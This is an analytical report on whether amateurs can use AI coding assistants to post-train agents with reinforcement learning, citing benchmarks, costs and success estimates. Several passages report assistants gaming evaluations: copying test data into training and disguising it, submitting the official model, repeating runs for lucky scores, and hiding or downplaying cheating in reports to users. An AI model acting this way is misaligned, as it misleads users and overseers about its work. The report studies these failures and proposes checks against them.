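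Scores have risen quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 about six months later. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best assistant. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results from a later version of the benchmark with stronger protection against cheating. The highest are 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Kimi K3. In the paper's own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4% with written guidance and datasets downloaded in advance. The best assistants now score higher than formatting alone might explain, but they remain well below the official versions. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which may do better.

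OpenAI uses a shorter test, PostTrainBench Lite, with 12 combinations and five hours for each. The scoring is different:

score = (trained model − base model) / (official version − base model)

A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means matching the official version. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 53.0% on the Lite test and 27.8% on the full one, so an assistant's Lite score can be much higher than its full score. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI concludes that the new models choose data and run experiments better than GPT-5.5. But they often rely on a narrow set of strategies, and they can't yet reliably carry out a full training recipe for different models and goals.

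A high score on the leaderboard shows that an assistant can manage a training project, but not that it can train an agent by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard, describes the full score as a measure of broad post-training competence. The test covers a broad range of models and subjects, but the assistants used few methods. In the March results, every assistant relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude models tried GRPO, always after fine-tuning and with a simple check for correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, yet Opus scored higher overall. None of the seven benchmarks requires the trained model to use tools over many steps.

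### Building a reinforcement learning pipeline

Chen, Yang and colleagues test that skill more directly in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a benchmark of six tasks at three levels. The simplest tasks involve training on fixed data with rule-based scoring. The hardest require a complete loop, in which the model acts in an environment while the assistant's code collects the rollouts and trains on them. The benchmark records every submission and code change.

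The best result was on ALFWorld, the set of household tasks that Wang and colleagues used to compare algorithms. An assistant raised a model's success rate from 6.0% to 93.3% by fine-tuning the model and then using GRPO on fresh rollouts. Wang and colleagues' best algorithm also reached 93%, though the starting models and budgets may have differed. An assistant working alone can therefore build a training loop that works very well, at least for a well-known environment that already has tasks and a clear measure of success.

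On DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions through research, the gain was 2.75 points, which was within the noise. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of assistant. On interactive tasks, it went from almost nothing to 78 points when the language model was changed within the same framework. Someone who reads about the ALFWorld result and tries a weaker assistant could get no improvement.

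Supervised methods usually produced the best final model within the fixed budgets, and reinforcement learning did so only on ALFWorld. Choosing supervised fine-tuning is a good decision if it gives a larger gain for the same money. A regulator worried about agents would also care little which method produced them. But reinforcement learning is most useful where good examples to imitate are scarce.

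Chen and colleagues also gave each assistant a separate workspace and a grading service. An amateur starting a new project has neither, so the assistant would have to build the test as well as the training loop.

### Recurring mistakes

To teach language models to run training projects, Gao and colleagues built RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 training tasks based on published research and an existing evaluation platform. They recorded leading models working on these tasks and saw the same mistakes repeatedly.

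A base model needs the right settings and training to produce the special token that marks the end of a response. Assistants often left these settings unchanged and got a model that kept writing after its answer. Others tried one training recipe after another without reading the model's wrong answers, so they had no reason to expect the next recipe to work better. Some trained on too few examples, and some never submitted a finished model.

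Gao and colleagues added written instructions about these mistakes and compared 100 attempts from before the change with 100 from after it.

| Fault | Original instructions | Added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model doesn't stop properly | 23 | 14 |
| Too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| More than 90% synthetic data | 22 | 18 |
| No final model | 4 | 0 |

The assistants also needed fewer rounds of training, and the share of rounds that improved the model rose from 26% to about 36%. The instructions nearly eliminated the use of tiny datasets, but 14 of the 100 attempts still produced a model that didn't stop properly, even though the fix is well known.

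This is useful evidence about a newer kind of documentation, written for coding assistants as well as people. Thinking Machines Lab's collection of Tinker examples includes an AGENTS.md file, which an assistant normally reads when it starts work on a project, and "skills", which are sets of instructions it loads for particular jobs. Gao and colleagues used the same two formats. A novice who has never heard of an end-of-text token can benefit from a warning about it if the assistant reads the file. Such files work best for mistakes that many people have already made, and an assistant can't learn from them what a new reward should measure.

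### An open-weight assistant

Gao and colleagues next trained two open-weight Qwen models to act as assistants by having them imitate the best recorded attempts. The researchers removed attempts that showed the usual mistakes, involved cheating or failed to improve the model, which left 324 sessions.

| Assistant | PostTrainBench score | Combinations with a completed training run | Training rounds that helped |
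|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7% | 10 of 28 | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the sessions | 16.5% | 24 of 28 | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08% | 15 of 28 | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained on the sessions | 29.95% | 28 of 28 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | 28 of 28 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | 28 of 28 | 49% |

Before this training, the smaller Qwen model was almost useless as an assistant, scoring barely above the 7.5% that the base models get with no training. After training, the larger one scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5. All the models in the table had the extra guidance and downloaded datasets that come with Gao and colleagues' test setup, so an amateur without them might see lower scores.

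The larger model's new skill was also uneven. On the Lite test, the model closed 95% of the gap to the official versions on tool calls and 69% on school-level maths, but none of it on competition maths. Few of the recorded attempts at difficult maths had improved a model, so it had few successes to imitate. Its own runs succeeded mostly when it chose better data, set the end-of-text token correctly and trained all the weights.

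The result means that it would not be enough for regulators to control commercial assistants. OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse to help someone turn a simple tool into an agent, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight assistant that people have already downloaded. Gao and colleagues have also published their code and data.

### Inventing a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a technique as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated almost identical runs to get a better score by chance, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the original paper during training did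 better but still fell short of the human method. Amateurs only need to use existing training methods, which is easier than inventing them, so the low scores matter less here than the misleading write-ups.

### Helping an expert

Experts can already hand a lot of the work to AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training configurations, select GPUs and run Luna's post-training script. But this happened inside a company with experienced staff and plenty of hardware, so it is weak evidence of what Sol could do for a beginner.

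OpenAI has also tested whether its models can find real bugs in its research experiments. The test has 41 problems, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. According to its system card, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 problems. This is strong evidence that an assistant can help with diagnosis, which has been one of the hardest skills for an amateur to acquire. However, researchers had already found these bugs, and in most of the problems it was presumably clear that something was wrong. A novice who sees the reward curve rising may not suspect a bug, and so may never ask the assistant to look for one.

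*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) similarly found that assistants were better at engineering than at research judgement. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. An expert could have supplied some of the missing direction, but a novice would find that much harder.

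### Helping a novice

A controlled trial would best measure how much assistants help novices. Programmers who had never trained a model would receive the same task and budget, and a random half would get an assistant. Independent testers would score the finished models on hidden tasks. Assistants working alone would form a third group, to show whether the novices added anything. No study cited here uses this design.

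Without such a trial, the scores of assistants working alone give a rough minimum for what a novice could achieve with one, because the novice can let the assistant work without intervening. But a novice might do worse by interrupting a good run, asking for the wrong thing, or choosing the worst of several models because its reported score was highest.

Studies in other fields have also measured "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from an AI system. They can show whether novices ask useful questions and follow the answers, but the size of the effect may not carry over to model training. In biology, for example, a novice still has to do the laboratory work by hand, whereas an assistant can type every command in a training project, so the uplift could be larger. But bad advice is harder to recognise than in ordinary programming, because a broken training run can look normal.

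Of the five skills, assistants are best at running the systems. They install software, write training loops and recover from errors, and a hosted service can handle much of the rest. But most of the tests used only one GPU, so they don't show how well an assistant would manage hundreds of sandboxes for days.

AI coding assistants are adequate at choosing algorithms and settings. They can suggest the standard methods, and sensible defaults are usually good enough. Their tendency to choose supervised fine-tuning may save an amateur money. But they still make basic planning mistakes, such as starting a 15-hour job when only ten hours are available.

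How well an assistant diagnoses problems depends heavily on what the user asks for. Astra's result suggests that a strong assistant can find most bugs once someone directs it to a problem. Without that direction, assistants often change the training recipe before studying what went wrong. A novice can partly correct this by asking the assistant to show and explain several failed rollouts before the next run.

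Researchers have tested assistants less on task and reward design, because most benchmarks provide the goal and the scoring. Assistants can do much of the routine work. Gao and colleagues used them to find datasets, install evaluation code and check that it ran, which turned 547 candidate sources into 315 working tasks, mostly converted from tests that researchers had already designed. For a new kind of agent, an assistant can write a verifier in minutes, but the user has to decide whether it measures the right thing. Claude wrote all the code for Austin's *ai-trains-ai*, but Austin still had to choose the agent's reward.

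Evaluation is the riskiest skill to hand over to an AI assistant, because an assistant that both trains and tests the model can make its own work look better than it is.

### Could a novice notice the errors?

The cheating in PostTrainBench shows how hard this could be. The judge flagged 23 cases in an audit of assistants added later to the March results. Twelve came from Opus 4.6, which had 84 runs. In one, it copied test problems into the training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official model.

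Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and rule-breaking because the best-performing assistant also broke the rules most often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro performed second best and was never flagged for breaking them, so an assistant can perform well without cheating.

Some violations may have been accidents. The public dataset for the tool-call benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. A novice could easily make the same mistake. In another run, the assistant noted that the rules banned it from using OpenAI's models to generate training data, then used them for that purpose more than four hours later. The rule was probably no longer in its working context by then.

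All these violations would have looked like success to someone who saw only the final score. The assistant's own summary may not reveal them either. In tests that OpenAI reports, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. Sol often omitted or downplayed its cheating in messages to the user, while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning. A monitor with access to the reasoning was much more reliable than one with access only to the actions, but ordinary users may not be able to see the full reasoning.

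A novice can still catch many errors with checks that need little knowledge of machine learning:

| Error | What the user might see | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| The run will take too long | A progress bar that hardly moves | Ask for a time estimate after the first few steps |
| The model doesn't stop properly | Answers that continue past the end | Read ten complete outputs |
| The assistant keeps changing the recipe blindly | Many runs with little improvement | Ask for examples of failures before each new run |
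| The training data includes the test | An excellent score | Keep the final test tasks where the assistant can't read them |
| The assistant repeats runs and reports the best | A small but steady gain | Count the runs, then retest the chosen model on new tasks |

Keeping the final test away from the assistant is the most valuable of these checks. It protects against both deliberate cheating and accidents, and the user doesn't have to understand the training code. The assistant can help write the test, but only in a separate session that stores the tasks where the training session can't reach them. The user then has to run the test and read some of the results.

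This still doesn't protect a novice who has asked for the wrong thing, since the hidden test may contain the same mistake as the reward. Someone training a customer-support agent, for instance, has to know what a good answer looks like. Many amateurs will know what good results look like in their own work, even if they know nothing about reinforcement learning.

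## How many actors can realistically succeed?

In a year with today's tools, perhaps 14,000 people could complete a tutorial on training a model by reinforcement learning, and about 500 amateurs or small teams could make a model measurably better at one narrow task. About nine could produce a generally better terminal or coding agent. None would reach the frontier through their own training. The nonzero estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five, mainly because nobody knows how many people try.

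### Four levels of success

The table gives rough requirements for a whole project, including failed runs.

| Level | What counts as success | People and time | Money | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | A published example runs to the end | One person, a day or a weekend | $0–50 | Python and installing software |
| Narrow skill | A real gain on new tasks of one kind | One to three people, a few weeks | $100–2,000 | Also designing tasks and rewards, and testing |
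| General agent | A real gain on an outside benchmark of varied terminal or coding work | One to five people, several months | $10,000–50,000 | Also running hundreds of sandboxes and diagnosing long runs |
| Frontier agent | Performance close to the leading companies' agents | Dozens of specialists | Millions of dollars | All of these, at a much larger scale |

A single run on a narrow task usually costs less than $1,000. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), GRPO averaged about 80 hours on two to four H100s, which would cost $300–600 at the rate tsnewnami paid. But careful projects need more than one run. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) describes 18 runs on a single A100, with three random seeds for each of six partly trained versions of a model.

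An AI assistant can do most of the programming at this level. For *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), Claude wrote the data pipeline, the training and evaluation harness, and the analysis scripts. The researchers handled the experimental design, answer checking and choice of metrics themselves. An amateur with the same assistant would still need those skills.

Training a general agent costs much more because the tasks are longer and more varied. One Tmax run costs about $6,000 to $9,000 including sandboxes, and few teams would succeed on the first attempt. Companies with ample hardware also economise. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model for office use. Its supervised fine-tuning alone took 57 hours on 32 H100s, which would cost about $3,400 at tsnewnami's rate. To save money, the developers used an eight-billion-parameter model to find the best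 way to combine several kinds of task in one GRPO run.

### How far away is the frontier?

According to Lambert, frontier companies train agents on about a million environments, roughly 74 times as many as Tmax had. The next table compares a two-day Tmax run with the reinforcement learning stage of three larger models discussed in his lecture.

| Model | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Compared with Tmax |
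|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax | 64 for 2 days | 3,100 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | not stated | 140,000 | 46 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | 2,048 for 9 days | 440,000 | 140 times |
| Beam (October 2026) | 10,500 for 4 weeks | 7.1 million | 2,300 times |

Beam's GPUs are also much newer than the H100s used for Tmax, so the real gap is wider. Even at tsnewnami's H100 rate, Beam's reinforcement learning would cost about $13 million. The training used more than 100 million rollouts, and each needed a task and a score.

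At the same rate, the computing for Inkling 2 Small would cost about $830,000, which a wealthy individual could afford. A few people may be enough to keep such a run going. Marin, an open research project, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Google's chips, and "most days there was just one person keeping the run moving", according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). But that run trained the model to predict the next token, which needs no sandboxes or verifiers, and the project had already trained a smaller model. An amateur with $830,000 would still have to obtain hundreds of thousands of reliable training environments.

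An amateur can also get close to the frontier by downloading a very strong open-weight model and training it a little further. At Tinker's prices, a small run with the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi model would cost about $3,500. This doesn't count as reaching the frontier through one's own training, because nearly all of the agent's ability would come from the company that released the model.

### Counting the people who try

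Public figures for participation are large, but most of them measure something other than successful reinforcement learning.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* reports three million downloads a month for the TRL training library. A public script for tracking these downloads, hosted on Hugging Face, counts every time a computer fetches the library's files. One person who starts a new rented machine each day can account for dozens of downloads, and automated tests add many more. Some people install TRL only because another project they use, such as Unsloth, builds on it, and many use it only for supervised fine-tuning. The figure excludes anyone who trains with verl, prime-rl or Tinker. According to Ecosyste.ms, TRL had 17,046 stars (bookmarks) and 2,430 forks (personal copies of the code) on GitHub in January 2026, but people who star or fork a project may never run it.

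Published models are better evidence because somebody had to produce them. TRL's maintainer qgallouedec reports that more than 130,000 public models were trained with the library, but that figure covers all its methods. In April 2025, a Hugging Face search for models tagged "GRPO" found only 91, and more than half on the first page were compressed copies of other people's models. Hugging Face's page for *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, now lists more than 1,000 models that cite it, though the site doesn't show the exact number.

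Counts of models adapted from Qwen are much higher and vary with the definition. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000, while a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448. An earlier Hugging Face review (2026) gave 113,000 for the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. People added 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of roughly 70,000 a year. Most of these models are probably compressed copies or supervised fine-tunes.

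Even a model that someone really trained may be only a test. Hugging Face's *training methods bootstrap*, a sample of public model pages, contains many pages with no downloads and an unedited, automatically generated description. One entry is a version saved at step 80 of a single experiment, so a project that uploads all its saved versions can look like dozens of models. But none of these counts includes private models.

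Google ran a contest in which developers taught small Gemma models to reason, using its Tunix library and nine hours of free computing. *How the Community Trained Gemma to "Think" with Tunix and TPUs* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 11,000 entrants and over 300 high-quality submissions, or about 3%. Many entrants probably never started, so the success rate among those who seriously tried was higher. But "high-quality" was the organisers' judgement and doesn't mean that every model passed an independent test. The models also answered questions without using tools. The members of the second-placed team were hardly beginners, as they added their own training method to the library.

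Scaler planned an even larger contest in India, based on OpenEnv, with 20,000 teams, of which 3,000 would advance. The organisers required basic Python but no experience with reinforcement learning. However, in the first round teams only had to build an environment, not train a model.

One entrant, akashkathole (2026), trained a Qwen model to reconcile tax records. Its average reward was 69% higher than a prompted baseline's. But that average covered only five results, and akashkathole also found that a three-step shortcut could earn more reward than 50 steps of legitimate work, so it is unclear whether the model improved, even though akashkathole finished the project.

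Course enrolments are even weaker evidence of results. PyTorch's *AgentX–AgentBeats Competition* mentions about 40,000 registered learners on Berkeley's online course about agents. Many people who register for a free course never finish it, and this one covers much more than training.

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't give a customer count in its review of Tinker's first year. It says large companies now shape its priorities, so a count would include many users who aren't amateurs. Prime Intellect reported hundreds of users during its trial period. Customer figures also leave out everyone who trains on their own hardware or rents bare GPUs.

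Research groups probably produce more general agents than hobbyists do. In 2026 alone, Ivison et al., Yao et al. and Mehta et al. each reported gains on outside benchmarks. The clearest result from a single developer is still Austin's Orca-Agent. The research groups aren't amateurs, but they matter because they often publish their models or methods.

### The estimate

The number of amateurs who succeed in a year is the product of four quantities:

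successes = people able to try × share who try × share who finish × share with a real gain

The table gives a low and a high estimate of how many actors can realistically succeed at each level. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement. A team counts as one actor, and at the tutorial level, finishing the tutorial counts as success.

| Assumption | Tutorial | Narrow skill | General agent |
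|---|---|---|---|
| Able to try | 100,000–1,000,000 | 100,000–1,000,000 | 2,000–20,000 |
| Share who try within a year | 5–20% | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| Share of those who finish | 30–70% | 20–50% | 10–40% |
| Share of finishers with a real gain | not required | 10–50% | 20–50% |
| **Result with all the low values** | 1,500 | 20 | 0.4 |
| **Middle estimate** | 14,000 | 500 | 9 |
| **Result with all the high values** | 140,000 | 12,500 | 200 |

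For a narrow skill, for example, the low result is 100,000 × 1% × 20% × 10% = 20. The middle estimate is the square root of the product of the low and high results, which suits numbers that could be several times too high or too low.

The lower figure of 100,000 people is somewhat more than the Berkeley learners, Tunix entrants and planned Indian teams combined. The upper figure is only about one in 13 of Hugging Face's 13 million users, because many of them just download models. For a general agent, the estimate assumes that one in 50 of these people has the systems experience and can find at least $10,000 or a sponsor. There is little direct evidence for that share, but it is at least consistent with the 416 stars on Austin's terminal-training project (published as Danau5tin), about 2% as many as TRL has.

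The low value of 10% for real gains on a narrow task is based on retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, in which only one of nine published models clearly improved across a range of maths tests. The high value is 50% because many projects fix simple mistakes, such as garbled tool calls, where a real gain is easier to get. For general agents, the low value is 20% because teams that finish one have usually had more practice.

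All four assumptions are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once. If each pair of values covers 90% of the possibilities and the errors are independent, the middle estimate for a narrow skill could be wrong by a factor of

e^(½ × √(ln²10 + ln²5 + ln²2.5 + ln²5)) ≈ 5.4

in either direction. The numbers inside the logarithms are the ratios of the high values to the low ones. This gives a likely range of about 90 to 2,700 people or teams for a narrow skill. The same calculation gives 3,500 to 59,000 for a tutorial and 2 to 46 for a general agent.

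The result for narrow skills seems plausible, given that one contest received 300 good entries. The middle estimate of nine general agents a year may be too high, because it would mean most people who succeed at this level attract little public attention. Some certainly keep their agents private, but the true number could well be closer to two than nine.

### Which assumption matters most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time from its low value to its high one and keeps the others in the middle.

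| Assumption changed | Narrow skill | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Able to try | 160 → 1,600 | 3 → 28 |
| Share who try | 220 → 1,100 | 4 → 20 |
| Share who finish | 320 → 790 | 4 → 18 |
| Share with a real gain | 220 → 1,100 | 6 → 14 |

The number of people able to try affects the estimate most, for both narrow skills and general agents. That number and the share who try determine how many attempts are made each year, which could be anywhere from 1,000 to 50,000 for narrow skills and from 20 to 1,000 for general agents. Better data on attempts would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on failure rates. Hosted services could provide some of this data by publishing how many customers start a reinforcement learning run.

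For general agents, the number of people able to try depends heavily on money. If costs fell enough for one in five people in the larger pool to take part, instead of one in 50, the middle estimate would rise from nine to about 90.

Better technical help could have a similar effect. If every attempt finished and produced a real gain, the middle estimates would rise by a factor of about 15, to about 7,000 for narrow skills and 140 for general agents. That is the most a perfect AI assistant could add without attracting more people, though it would probably attract more people too.

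### Does it matter how many people succeed?

A regulator could find nine successes a year reassuring, because it means that nearly everyone still lacks the skill or money to train a general agent. Lambert's description of frontier training as mainly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput supports part of this view, though he isn't discussing regulation. Ivison and colleagues warn that even Tmax's scale may be beyond academic groups.

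However, only the person who trains an agent needs the skill to train it, because everyone else can copy the weights. A rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-8B is about 0.2 GB, so it downloads in minutes, and running it requires no knowledge of reinforcement learning. The number of users then depends on how many people want the agent rather than how many could have trained it.

People already copy and redistribute models in this way. The April 2025 list of GRPO models on Hugging Face included Bellatrix, a one-billion-parameter reasoning model, and ten compressed versions of it from three other accounts. The sample of Hugging Face model pages includes what looks like a copy of OmniCoder-9B, a coding agent fine-tuned on 425,000 agent transcripts, posted by an unrelated user. It had only 33 downloads, but it shows that creating a second source takes little work. According to Hugging Face, developers without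 a known affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from about 17% before 2022, and many of them compress, adapt or repost other people's models.

Under the assumptions above, at least one team a year is very likely to succeed. Success is almost certain with the middle values. With all the low values, 20 teams would each have a 2% chance, so the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. The result would become public only if a successful team released its agent. If each of nine successful teams had a 10% chance of doing so, the probability of at least one public release would be about 61%. Including research groups would raise this probability further.

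Copying has limits, though. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, and Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. When users move to a newer model, somebody has to repeat the training. An agent may also do worse in a different harness, and a narrow agent is useful only to people with the same task.

Many people want a general coding agent, and someone who trains one is likely to share it, so one success is enough to make it widely available. Skill is a stronger barrier to an unusual or harmful ability that nobody has published, because the people who want it have to train it themselves. They can keep trying after a failure, so their chance of eventually succeeding is higher than the average success rate for a single project.

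### Released models that are already agents

At present, most people who want an agent don't need to train one. Qwen3.6-27B scored 43.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before any further training, while the nine-billion-parameter model scored 29.6% after Tmax training. Downloading the larger model is easier than training the smaller one and gives a better result, provided the user has the hardware to run it.

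Cohere released Tiny Aya, a three-billion-parameter model that covers more than 70 languages, without support for tool calls, which makes it closer to the simple tools that a restrictive policy would allow. qgallouedec called turning it into an agent "simple" and published a worked example that uses supervised fine-tuning. The example teaches the model to call tools, which is a much smaller achievement than completing long tasks reliably. But a tools-only policy would most obviously rely on people not taking this step, and instructions for it are already public.

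Such a policy also couldn't recall agents that people have already downloaded. People could keep using these agents or train a new tool-only model on their successful transcripts, as Wu and colleagues did with transcripts from a larger open-weight model. The scarcity of skilled amateurs would matter most if a newly released tool-only model were much more capable than any existing open-weight agent, because people couldn't download an equally strong agent instead and could only collect transcripts from agents weaker than the model they were training.
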